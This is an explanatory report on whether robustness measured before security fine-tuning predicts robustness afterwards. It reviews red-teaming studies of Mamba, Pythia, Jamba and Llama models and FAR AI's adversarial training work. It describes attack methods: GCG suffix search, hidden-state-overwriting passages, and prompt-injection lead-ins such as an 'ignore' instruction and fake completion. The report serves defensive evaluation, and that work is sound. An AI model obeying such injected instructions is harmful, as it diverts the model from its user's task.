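# Does a model's robustness before security fine-tuning predict its robustness afterwards?

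## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue it. Most organisations that use one train an existing model further for their own purposes instead of building one from scratch. Careful organisations first red-team the existing model to see how well it resists misuse, which means they attack it deliberately and record which attacks succeed. A model's robustness is the extent to which it keeps behaving as intended under such attacks.

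Suppose a bank wants an assistant for its security staff and has two candidate models. Its red team attacks both, succeeds 40% of the time against the first and 25% against the second, and recommends the second. The bank then trains that model on incident reports and vulnerability write-ups. It can attack the trained model again to measure its robustness, but it can't tell whether the first model would have been more robust after the same training without training that one too.

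One reason to test a model's robustness only before fine-tuning is that testing takes a lot of computing time. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six automated attack methods against 33 openly available models in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. The full set of attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per harmful request on one high-end Nvidia chip. At that rate, testing one model on all 300 of their requests takes about six days. A team with several candidate models and several rounds of training to do therefore has a motive to assume that the early result still holds. Published experiments test parts of that assumption, but none appears to test all of it.

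### Stages of training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, on general text or images. A language model is given a passage and predicts what comes next, and training then adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) towards the right answer. The resulting model can continue a text but has no particular habit of answering questions or declining them. Instruction tuning teaches it to do both by training it on requests paired with good replies, which for harmful requests are refusals. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers often call everything after pre-training "post-training". For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes pre-training on a general-purpose corpus, then post-training on various tasks, on tool use and on demonstrations of correct refusals.

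The starting model is the model as it stands before the fine-tuning in question, whether or not it has already been instruction-tuned. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta has already trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them, is the starting model for a team that fine-tunes it on security reports. Starting robustness is the robustness the team measures before its own fine-tuning, and final robustness is what it measures afterwards. The kind of starting model matters because one fresh from pre-training has hardly any refusals to break, so a study has to measure its robustness another way, such as by testing whether an attacker can make it misclassify a message.

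### What a red team measures

Two kinds of attack on language models come up most often. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on someone's behalf: an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and they divert the model from its user's task. The usual score for either is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants:

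attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

A lower rate means a more robust model, but the rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Beyer and colleagues tried up to 727 wordings of each harmful request and scored the request as a success if any wording led to a reply that two separate classifier models both flagged as harmful. When they made each request only once, in plain wording, the rate was generally below 5%, except on models that the full set of attacks beat nearly every time. A rate of 25% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the number of tries, and a before-and-after comparison is fair only if both stay the same.

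Attacks can also be either fixed or adaptive. An attacker chooses a fixed attack without regard to the model under test, but optimises an adaptive attack against that model. Beyer and colleagues used both kinds. The human-written jailbreak templates in their set are fixed, because every model gets the same ones. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is adaptive. It adds a string of characters to the request and repeatedly swaps them, using the target model's gradients to find swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. This distinction matters for fine-tuning because a string optimised against the starting model becomes a fixed attack when someone replays it on the fine-tuned version.

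### Two kinds of security fine-tuning

"Security fine-tuning" can mean either defensive fine-tuning or security-domain fine-tuning. Defensive fine-tuning is meant to make a model resist attacks. Its best-known form is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs paired with the correct response. Other forms include training against prompt injection and circuit-breaker training, which disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful output. Security-domain fine-tuning uses cyber security material to make a model better at security work, such as sorting vulnerability reports or explaining how a piece of malware behaves. It doesn't necessarily teach the model to withstand attacks. This report uses "security fine-tuning" when a statement covers both kinds.

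Defensive fine-tuning and security-domain fine-tuning can push robustness in opposite directions. Developers use defensive fine-tuning to lower the attack success rate. Security-domain fine-tuning affects robustness as a side effect, and there is some evidence that the effect is a small loss. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 476 questions and answers about cyber security and attacked it with three automated methods before and after. The average attack success rate rose slightly, from 18.8% to 21.7%. The rates they report all fit a test set of 80 prompts, which would make the rise seven more successes in 240 attempts. It is also unclear whether the security content caused the rise, since fine-tuning on 500 examples of legal text produced exactly the same average. Training on 4,994 openly harmful examples raised the rate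 to 61.7%.

The bank in the example could therefore find that its starting measurement underestimates the model's robustness after defensive fine-tuning and slightly overestimates it after security-domain fine-tuning. But Pandey and colleagues' main comparison has only one starting model, so it cannot show whether a second model would have lost more or less robustness, which the bank needs to know to choose between models.

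### Equal training

Two off-the-shelf models usually differ in architecture (the layout of the network), size, training data and the amount of computing used to train them, so a gap in robustness could come from any of these. Equal training means that the models share the same training data and amount of computing, so a difference in robustness can be attributed to something else, such as architecture or size. For example, if two architectures are trained equally and attacks succeed 40% of the time on one and 25% on the other, the training data doesn't explain the gap.

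An equal-training comparison controls only for training that has already happened. It does not measure either model after fine-tuning, so the more robust architecture could still gain less robustness from adversarial training, or lose more when it learns to read malware reports. Giving both models the same fine-tuning data does not settle this in advance, because the same thousand examples can change two networks by different amounts. Answering the question requires fine-tuning both models and measuring them again, ideally in a crossed design, where every starting model receives every fine-tuning treatment.

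### Three things "predict" can mean

The claim that starting robustness predicts final robustness can mean three things, and any one of them can be true while another is false. The level may carry over, so that a model with a 30% attack success rate before fine-tuning has a rate of about 30% afterwards. The order may carry over, so that the most robust of several starting models is still the most robust after they have all had the same fine-tuning. Or the particular attacks may carry over, so that the prompts that succeed against the starting model also succeed against the fine-tuned one.

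Take three invented models and put them through the same defensive fine-tuning.

| Model | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 14% |
| B | 45% | 11% |
| C | 30% | 3% |

Fine-tuning leaves the order of the models unchanged, and C is the best choice both before and after. The level changes so much that a team that had promised its managers a rate of 30% would have been wrong by a factor of ten. The next example uses three other invented models and a milder fine-tuning.

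| Model | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| D | 30% | 33% |
| E | 32% | 32% |
| F | 34% | 31% |

Here every model ends within three points of where it began and the average stays at 32%, but the order is reversed. A team that picked D as the most robust model now has the least robust of the three, though that choice lost it only two points. Gaps this narrow can also change order through measurement noise alone. The two claims are connected because small changes in level limit reordering. If no rate moves by more than three points, only models that started less than six points apart can swap. Large changes in level leave room for any reordering.

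Researchers usually express rank agreement, meaning how far two measurements put the same models in the same order, as Spearman's correlation. To calculate it, rank the models by each measurement, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and put the squares of the differences into this formula, where n is the number of models and there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

In the first table C ranks first, B second and A third, both before and after, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1, which is perfect agreement. In the second table D goes from first to third, E stays second and F goes from third to first. The squared differences are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 24 = −1, a complete reversal. A value near 0 would mean that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

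Spearman's correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so the first table can score a perfect 1 even though every rate in it drops sharply. It is also easy to read too much into the correlation when there are few models. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six. With two models, as in the bank's case, it would match half the time, and with seven, one time in 5,040.

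Real measurements also show that one rate can predict how models rank on another without predicting the values themselves. Across six families of models, Beyer and colleagues compared the rate for plain requests with the rate for their full set of attacks. The two rates were far apart and did not fall near a straight line, yet Spearman's correlation between them was 0.94. Each model was not fine-tuned between the two measurements, so this is evidence that an attack that needs little compute can stand in for one that needs more when ranking models. It leaves open whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning can stand in for one taken afterwards.

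Testing the claim about particular attacks requires replaying the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose a red team has 100 attack prompts, of which 30 succeed against a model before fine-tuning and 30 succeed after it. The level is unchanged, but the second 30 might be the same prompts as the first or entirely different ones. If the two sets were unrelated, about nine prompts would appear in both by chance. The overlap matters most to a team that tests each new version against a list of known successful attacks. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the order carries over, and someone who has to stay under a fixed limit on attack success needs to know whether the level does.

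### Where one model's tests stand for another's

Developers rely on some version of the assumption when they publish results from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training, that is older than the one they release. xAI ran all the evaluations in its Grok 4 Fast card on a near-final checkpoint. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results on the final deployed checkpoint unless it notes otherwise, but outside evaluators tested the model's refusal policy on an early snapshot. In *Scope of testing*, part of the card for its o1 model, OpenAI explains that it judged its earlier frontier tests applicable because the changes after a near-final checkpoint were incremental post-training improvements on the same base model. Some updates do include their own robustness sections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update card from October, has sections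 on jailbreaks and prompt injection. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which concerns only the most advanced models, treats fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model, though the code has no rule for "derived" models as such. Signatories need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but they must update their report to the regulator if a material change, "such as through further post-training", undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A separate clause lets a signatory skip independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The model must raise no materially different risk scenario, and its scores on light-weight benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences or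 minor capability gains that add no material risk. It must also have no known difference, such as in its safety mitigations, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. Whether a round of fine-tuning counts as such a difference depends on whether anyone can foresee its effect on robustness.

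## Mamba and Pythia: two architectures trained on the same text

Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b are openly available language models that differ mainly in architecture. Each has about 2.8 billion weights and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. *Mamba* (2023), in which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the Mamba architecture, reports in a section reprinted by HackerNoon that Pythia had the same dataset, the same training length of 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) and the same method of splitting text into tokens. Both models can read 2,048 tokens at once. Their training was nearly the same, though other settings, such as the learning rate, may have differed.

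*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* reports that earlier comparisons of the two architectures on the same data were small, using models with fewer than 3 billion weights trained on fewer than a trillion tokens.

Alexandre Le Mercier, Chris Develder and Thomas Demeester, who also built the attack detector *CLASP* (2026), tested whether a short hostile passage could make either model, before any fine-tuning, lose track of what it had just read. Unlike a jailbreak, this attack doesn't make the model produce anything forbidden. It would still matter to the bank's security assistant, because an intruder who could plant a sentence in a long incident report might make the assistant lose track of the evidence that came before it.

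### Two kinds of memory

Pythia is a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token it has processed. A mechanism called attention compares the current token with all the stored ones and draws most heavily on the closest matches. New text adds entries to this store without changing the old ones, so the model can still use facts that came before a hostile sentence, though the sentence may draw attention away from them. The drawback is that the store grows with every token, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

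Mamba is a state space model. It has no such store. Instead it keeps a block of numbers of fixed size, called the hidden state, and updates it after each token:

new state = (share kept × old state) + contribution of the new token

In the usual notation this is hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ. The model doesn't keep the tokens, so the state has to hold everything a later answer will need. The share kept, Aₜ, is always between 0 and 1, and Mamba calculates it afresh from each token. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) calls it an input-dependent decay factor. Gu and Dao call the general idea selectivity, meaning that a filler word can have little effect on the state while an important one can replace much of it. Because Mamba keeps only the state, it takes little compute to run on long texts, but later tokens can't bring back information that has faded from the state.

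In a state space model, the influence of earlier tokens fades even without an attacker. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that within one layer, a token's influence on a later output shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. The rate depends on the largest share of the state that any token leaves in place. If that share were 99%, less than 1% of the original state would remain after 500 tokens. They also hid a false statement in long documents and asked two models to find it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was, while Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when it was near the end than near the beginning.

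An attacker can speed up the fading by choosing tokens that make the model keep very little of its old state. If each of six tokens leaves at most 30% of that state, at most 0.3⁶ of it survives, or about 0.07%. More generally, L tokens that each leave at most a share ρ together leave at most ρᴸ. Le Mercier and colleagues derived this bound and checked it on Mamba's first layer. The state there was almost the same after a text followed by six chosen tokens as after the six tokens alone (a similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction).

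That result covers one layer, and Mamba has many. Each layer also has a bypass that carries the current token around the hidden state, and the researchers say it is impossible to determine from theory alone how much this weakens the attack. In their experiments, passages that almost completely overwrote the first layer often did less damage to the model's answers than passages in ordinary English. The effect on answers therefore has to be measured directly.

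### What the attack did to each model

The researchers' benchmark, RoBench-25, uses 120 abstracts of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The papers are newer than either model, so neither can have seen them in training. Each abstract comes with two true-or-false questions, one whose answer is true and one whose answer is false. The model reads an abstract, then a hostile passage, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions about the first one. The researchers wrote seven hostile passages in ordinary language, and also ran the test without one.

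A model that guesses gets half the questions right, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, with anything below 0 counted as 0

A score of 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means every answer is right, so higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate. The researchers also tried two simple defences in the prompt: a warning at the start not to forget anything, and a reminder of the relevant abstract just before the questions. The attacked columns below are averages over the first six passages.

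| Defence in the prompt | Mamba, no attack | Mamba, attacked | Pythia, no attack | Pythia, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| Reminder | 0.275 | 0.147 | 0.058 | 0.087 |
| Warning | 0.192 | 0.118 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Both | 0.208 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.018 |

The table leaves out the seventh passage because a scoring fault made it appear to reduce Mamba's skill to exactly 0 in every setting. According to a later appendix to the study, the program that extracted Mamba's answers cut off their first letter, so "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. Scored properly, Mamba got 59.7% of the questions right under this passage across the four settings, only slightly below the 61.5% it got with no attack. With the corrected score included, Mamba's average skill under attack, with no defence in the prompt, is about 0.09. Pythia's average over all seven passages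 is about 0.053.

Mamba clearly lost skill, but it is much less clear that Pythia resisted the attack, because it had almost no skill to lose. Guessing on the 240 questions gives 120 right answers on average. Mamba's score of 0.242 is equivalent to 149 right answers, and Pythia's 0.033 is equivalent to 124. Pythia could therefore lose only about four right answers before its score reached zero, however badly the attack affected it.

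Percentages make these changes look larger than they are. An early version of the study reports a 71% fall for Mamba and a 58% rise for Pythia, both on prompts with the reminder. The published scores for those prompts show a fall of about 54% and a rise of just under 50%. The 58% figure matches Pythia's result on prompts without any defence, where its score rose from 0.033 to 0.053, or two or three more right answers out of 240.

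Mamba also scored higher than Pythia under attack in all four rows of the table. Ranking the models by how much skill they lost would therefore favor Pythia, while ranking them by skill under attack would favor Mamba. Both models scored too low for either ranking to be much use in choosing an assistant, but because the rankings disagree, "more robust" needs a definition before anyone can ask whether it carries over to the fine-tuned models.

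A fairer test of attention needs a transformer that can do the task. Le Mercier and colleagues also ran SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of about the same size, and found that none of the passages affected it, apart from the same scoring fault. This partly answers the objection that Pythia was too weak to test, but SmolLM3-3B learned from different text than Mamba-2.8b and, unlike Mamba-2.8b, has had instruction tuning. Its resistance could come from either of these differences as well as from attention.

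### How far the hidden state explains the loss

Mamba might have done badly because it obeyed an instruction to forget, which would be a different weakness from an overwritten state. The researchers tested this with a larger set of passages, of which 108 remained after they removed those affected by the scoring fault. Mamba's accuracy was 59.2% without an attack and 51.7% with the most damaging passage. A reworded version of that passage, which told the model that the information was safe and would stay, still lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so obedience can't explain most of the loss. The researchers describe the overall effect as modest, and picking the worst of 108 results will somewhat overstate the damage because of chance variation.

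They also looked for signs of the attack inside Mamba. They measured the size of one middle layer's output just after the hostile passage and found a correlation of −0.97 with the skill score, meaning that larger outputs went with worse answers. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that figure suggests, because the published numbers reproduce the −0.97 only if the seventh passage keeps its faulty score of 0. With the corrected score, which averages about 0.19 across the four settings, the correlation weakens to about −0.5. Without the seventh passage it is about −0.94, but that leaves only seven points.

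*CLASP* uses a broader set of internal signals and trains a separate classifier to spot hostile passages from the outputs of Mamba's layers. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3% on whole documents and averaged 91.6% on passages built differently from those in its training. *CLASP* tested the classifier on job applicants' résumés, so its accuracy on other material is unknown. A detector like this can protect a model without changing its weights, so a team could add it before or after fine-tuning, but it doesn't make the model itself more robust.

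Wang and colleagues found a larger difference between the architectures when they had models sort small pictures, each turned into a sequence of 1,024 pixels, into ten classes. When the researchers replaced the last 32 pixels with random noise, Mamba's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 12.6%, close to guessing, while a transformer's fell from 58.0% to 53.5%. When they corrupted the first 32 pixels instead, Mamba still scored 65.8% and the transformer fell to 44.7%. Which architecture was more robust therefore depended on where the noise was. H3, another state space model, fell only from 65.4% to 56.9% when the last pixels were corrupted, so the weakness also varies a good deal among state space models. Random noise is a fixed attack, and an adaptive one might rank the models differently.

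### Whether the weakness survives fine-tuning

Neither Mamba-2.8b nor Pythia-2.8b had any fine-tuning in these experiments, so the comparison measures only their robustness before fine-tuning. Le Mercier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "this vulnerability does not disappear with scale or finetuning". Their main evidence is Jamba-1.7-Mini, an instruction-tuned hybrid model with 52 billion weights and about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

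The attack hardly affected Jamba on RoBench-25. Jamba scored 1.000 with no attack and no defence in the prompt, and at least 0.992 under each of the seven passages. A different string, which included a special end-of-text marker, reduced both Jamba's and Pythia's scores to 0. Pythia has no recurrent hidden state to overwrite, so the researchers treat this as a mixed failure that isn't specific to state space models.

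The evidence that the weakness persists comes from a second benchmark, which measures prompt injection on simple tasks such as spam detection. The researchers compared Jamba with two instruction-tuned transformers from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They inserted the injected instruction into the text on its own, and then after various kinds of lead-in. The "fake completion" lead-in makes the model's first task look finished, and "combined" uses all the kinds together. The scores below measure attack success, so lower is better.

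| Lead-in before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| "Ignore" instruction | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake completion | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The researchers base their argument on the first and last rows. The combined lead-in multiplied Jamba's attack success by 1.516, the smaller Llama's by 1.265 and the larger Llama's by 0.607. If the lead-in works by overwriting the hidden state, Jamba should show the largest increase because it is made mostly of Mamba layers, and it did.

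The other rows fit that explanation less well. Fake completion alone multiplied attack success by 1.455 for Jamba and by 1.463 for the 70B Llama, which has no hidden state of this kind. Jamba's rate still rose more in absolute terms, by 0.223 against 0.126, because it started higher. Escape characters multiplied the 70B Llama's rate by 1.426 and Jamba's by only 1.153. The "ignore" instruction multiplied Jamba's rate by 1.249 and the 8B Llama's by 1.236, which is almost the same. The standard deviations for these scores run from about 0.06 to 0.18, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

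A footnote in the study offers another reason for the 70B Llama's low score under the combined lead-in, which includes an "ignore" instruction. That instruction by itself already halved the model's attack success. The researchers link this to the model's strong alignment, meaning its training to behave as its developers intend. If they are right, part of the gap between Jamba and the 70B Llama comes from fine-tuning and not from architecture. Jamba and the Llamas also lack the equal training that made Mamba and Pythia worth comparing, since they differ in size, pre-training data and instruction tuning. The experiment didn't measure any of the three models before instruction tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning narrowed, widened or created a gap.

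Jamba was the least robust of the three models in every row, including the one with no lead-in. Someone choosing between these finished models could reasonably use that result, but it doesn't follow that a hybrid will be less robust than a transformer after both have had the same fine-tuning.

### Newer Mamba models

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested Mamba-2, a later design. In the original Mamba, different parts of the state can fade at different rates. Mamba-2 divides the state into groups called heads, each with a single rate. One token can therefore wipe a whole head, but an attacker has to find tokens that wipe many heads together.

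Mamba-2-2.7b had little skill to begin with. It scored 0.117 with the reminder in the prompt, equivalent to 134 right answers out of 240. Of the seven original passages, three lowered the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, one barely changed it, and three raised it, in one case to 0.267. The researchers then tried 95 passages in search of ones that worked better against this model, and 37 reduced its skill to 0. All 37 shared one pattern, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, though the fall from 0.117 to 0 amounts to only about 14 answers. The apparent robustness of Mamba-2 depended heavily on the choice of attack, since it looked roughly as robust as before with the fixed passages but lost all its measurable skill with passages chosen against it.

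Nemotron-3-Nano is a hybrid from Nvidia with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. It has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, about twice Jamba's proportion of attention, and it has had instruction tuning. It scored 0.892 with no attack and between 0.900 and 1.000 under the first six passages. The seventh reduced it to 0.683. This is the same passage that exposed the scoring fault, but the fault drives scores to zero, so it doesn't readily explain a partial fall. The end-of-text marker that broke Jamba left Nemotron at 0.958. The researchers suggest that the extra attention gives Nemotron a stronger way to recover earlier information. Its different training could also account for the result, and they did not run the kind of targeted search on it that had defeated Mamba-2. (Nemotron-3-Nano comes up again below, as a model that has had defensive fine-tuning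 against prompt injection.)

Instruction-tuned models built purely on Mamba would be a better test than these hybrids because they have no attention layers. Falcon Mamba 7B Instruct, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is openly available, but it is larger than Mamba-2.8b and was trained on different data. Community fine-tunes of Mamba-2.8b itself also exist, such as Mamba-Chat. Running RoBench-25 on Mamba-Chat would give a before-and-after measurement of the same model, although the fine-tuning in between was ordinary chat training, not security fine-tuning. Testing whether the two architectures keep the same robustness ranking would also require giving Pythia-2.8b the same fine-tuning and using a task on which it starts well above chance.

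## Models of different sizes before and after adversarial training

Pythia-2.8b, the transformer in the Mamba comparison, is one of ten Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same text. Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, attacked models of various sizes from this family before and after adversarial training. This is close to the test the bank would need, although the bank's two candidates would probably differ in more than size.

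The study went through three versions, and its conclusions changed. The first, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), reported that larger models gain more from adversarial training than smaller ones. The second, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), extended adversarial training to larger models and found that it narrows the gap between large and small models. The final version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, ICML 2025), added a second family of models, Qwen2.5, and concluded that large and small models gain proportionally from it.

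### Turning a language model into a classifier

Pythia models have only been pre-trained, so the researchers measured robustness through classification instead of refusals. They replaced the layer that picks the next token with a small one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned each model on up to 20,000 labelled examples of a task. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies, choosing the more harmless of two replies, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words. The fullest results are for spam and film reviews. The starting model here is the finished classifier, because the security fine-tuning is the adversarial training that comes next.

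The Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. All were pre-trained on the same amount of data, so the larger models used more compute. The Qwen2.5 models, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, are less well matched. Their token counts are not public, but Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and each of the others on 10.5 trillion.

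Each attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text to make the model choose the wrong label. The simplest attack, RandomToken, keeps trying random tokens until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The main one is GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier, which here tries 128 single-token changes in each iteration and keeps the best. The final version also uses BEAST, a weaker attack. The number of iterations sets the attacker's budget. An attack counts only if the model had the text right without it:

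attack success rate = texts the attack flips from right to wrong ÷ texts the model got right before the attack

A poor classifier's ordinary mistakes therefore don't count against its robustness.

### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats a short cycle. In the later versions of the study, each round has four steps:

1. Attack training texts and add 200 attacked copies, with their correct labels, to a pool.
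2. Draw 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the original training data. The draw leans towards recent attacks and those the model gets most wrong.
3. Train the model on these 1,000 texts.
4. Save a copy of the model for testing and start the next round with a slightly stronger attack.

The first round uses 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones, and each round from the fourth on uses 800 attacked and 200 clean. The clean texts are included so that the model doesn't forget its task, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. GCG starts at 8 iterations and reaches 64 in the last round. The researchers lengthened the attack because a model soon learns to resist an attack of fixed strength, and the search then finds few new mistakes to train on.

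Larger models had fewer rounds, which kept total computation roughly similar. The smallest Pythia model had 60, a model with about a billion weights had 8 and the largest had 5.

### Size and robustness before adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models tended to be more robust, but not always. On film reviews, GCG succeeded about 99% of the time against the weakest Pythia classifiers and 15% against the largest. But on spam, Howe and colleagues found that the model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference to robustness.

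Much of the variation in robustness was due to chance. In the first version, Howe and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which change the new layer's initial weights, and with different checkpoints from late in pre-training. Both affected robustness a lot, the checkpoint more than the seed. The variation was at least as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in model size. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR AI's summary of this work, suggests this happens because training can settle on any of many solutions that handle clean text about equally well, only some of which also withstand attacks.

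Pythia's developers trained each size only once, so some of the difference between any two sizes may be due to chance variation between pre-training runs. The same could be true of the bank's two candidates. A gap between 40% and 25% might reappear if the attacks were repeated and still be weak evidence about the training recipe behind either model.

Size is also hard to separate from skill at the task. In the first version, accuracy on clean film reviews rose from 87.5% for the smallest model to 98% for the largest, so the larger models may have been more robust because they were better at judging reviews. The spam results fit this explanation, since nine of the ten models scored between 98.5% and 99% and size predicted robustness poorly. The word-length results count against it, because the later version found no gain in robustness even though accuracy rose with size from 84% to 98%.

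### The order afterwards

Adversarial training greatly reduced the attack success rate at every size. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia spam classifiers with up to 2.6 billion weights against 12 iterations of GCG. Before adversarial training, the attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models, and more than 75% of the time against the three smallest. After five rounds of training, the rate was below 10% for every model and at most 1% for the three largest. The final version of the paper uses an attack of 128 iterations, and the success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. A forecast that the rate would stay at its starting level would therefore have greatly overestimated the final rate.

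The ranking of models by robustness carried over better. The final version reports that larger models keep any initial advantage during adversarial training but do not extend it. The larger Pythia models stayed ahead throughout, while robustness varied less with size among the Qwen2.5 models. In both families, models of all sizes improved at similar rates.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that adversarial training narrows the gap. Suppose training cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 8% for a small model and from 60% to 6% for a large one. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, but the small model's rate is still a third higher. Someone who cares about the number of successful attacks might now consider the two models nearly equal, though their ranking has not changed. The first version's claim that larger models gain more is harder to reconcile with the final version.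 That claim came from a different training procedure and from models with fewer than a billion weights.

Starting and final robustness might be related only because size predicts both. The first version's spam results suggest that size predicted final robustness better than starting robustness did. According to *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, models with between 100 million and a billion weights were about equally robust before adversarial training. Afterwards, the three Pythia models in that range ranked in order of size. The comparison isn't exact, because the models that went through adversarial training were first trained on only 2,000 clean texts instead of the full dataset.

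The post mentions one exception to the order by size, between the two smallest models on film reviews. But it describes the 7.6-million-weight model as less robust than the 17.6-million-weight one, which fits the trend, so it presumably swaps the two models by mistake.

A better test would hold size constant. Several copies of one model, fine-tuned with different seeds, would differ in robustness by chance, and adversarial training would show whether the copies that started ahead stayed ahead. The FAR AI researchers used three seeds per size in much of their adversarial training, which could support this test, but they summarise each size by its median and range, which doesn't show whether the seed that started best also finished best. If the chance differences disappear after a few rounds, a starting measurement is useful only so far as it reflects something durable, such as size. If they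 persist, the measurement would help predict later robustness better than the model's specifications alone.

These results also come almost entirely from classifiers, and even the largest is about a sixth the size of the 70B Llama in the Jamba comparison. The final version includes some attacks on Qwen2.5 models that write replies, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection. Howe and colleagues describe these first results as similar to those for classifiers and recommend testing more models of this kind. Chat models add a complication because they can become harder to jailbreak by refusing more requests of every kind. A spam filter can't do the equivalent, since calling everything spam would ruin its accuracy on ordinary email.

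### Fewer examples, more computing

A model can end up more robust without being quicker to train, and training speed can be measured by the number of examples or the amount of computing. The larger models needed fewer examples. Five rounds of training used only 5,000 texts, including repeats, and reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less for the three largest spam classifiers in the second version.

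Part of this advantage may come from the training schedule. The number of GCG iterations increased during training and reached 64 in each model's last round. By round five, the largest Pythia model had finished training and faced all 64 iterations, while the smallest had 55 rounds left and had only reached about 13. At the same round, therefore, the larger model has trained against stronger attacks. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the first version used 10 iterations and the same number of rounds for every size, and larger models still became robust in fewer rounds.

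In computing, the smaller models came out ahead. Each round costs more with a larger model, and Howe and colleagues found that this outweighs the saving in rounds: larger models needed more computing to reach the same robustness. The first version works through an example in which a model with 17.6 million weights, after eight rounds, was more robust than one with 44.7 million weights after four. Multiplying each model's size by its number of training steps gives a rough cost:

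smaller model: 17.6 million × 2,900 steps = 51,040 million weight updates

larger model: 44.7 million × 1,250 steps = 55,875 million weight updates

The smaller model was thus more robust and took about 9% less compute to train. This figure excludes the search for attacks, which takes far more compute than the training steps because attacking a single text with 10 iterations means running the model about 1,280 times. The search's compute grows in proportion to the model's size, so eight rounds with the smaller model should still take less than four with the larger one.

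A smaller model may not catch up with a larger one by training for longer. Over 30 rounds in the first version, the gains diminished and the models appeared to level off at different attack success rates, which were lower for the larger models. But 30 rounds take much less compute for a small model than for a large one. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* acknowledges that the small models would need many more rounds to rule out that they can match the large models' robustness with the same compute. When examples are scarcer than compute, as when people write the attacks by hand, the larger model has a clear advantage.

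At every size, adversarial training improved robustness with much less compute than using a bigger model. In the second version, scaling up alone at best lowered the rate from 99% to 15%, on film reviews. Adversarial training lowered the rate from 95% to 2% using less than 2% as much compute as pre-training. Choosing a model by its starting robustness can therefore matter less than a modest amount of defensive fine-tuning.

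### Attacks that were not part of the training

The models could have learned to recognise one kind of attack without becoming more robust in general. To check, the researchers trained Pythia models against one attack and tested them against another. The table gives the final version's results.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, at the end of the text | Longer GCG search, same place | All sizes improve, and larger models keep their lead |
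| GCG, at the end | BEAST, a weaker attack | All sizes improve, in line with their robustness to GCG |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, 90% of the way through | Large models keep most of their robustness; small ones improve slowly or level off |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, at the beginning | No size improves reliably |
| RandomToken | GCG, at the end | Small models improve more than large ones |

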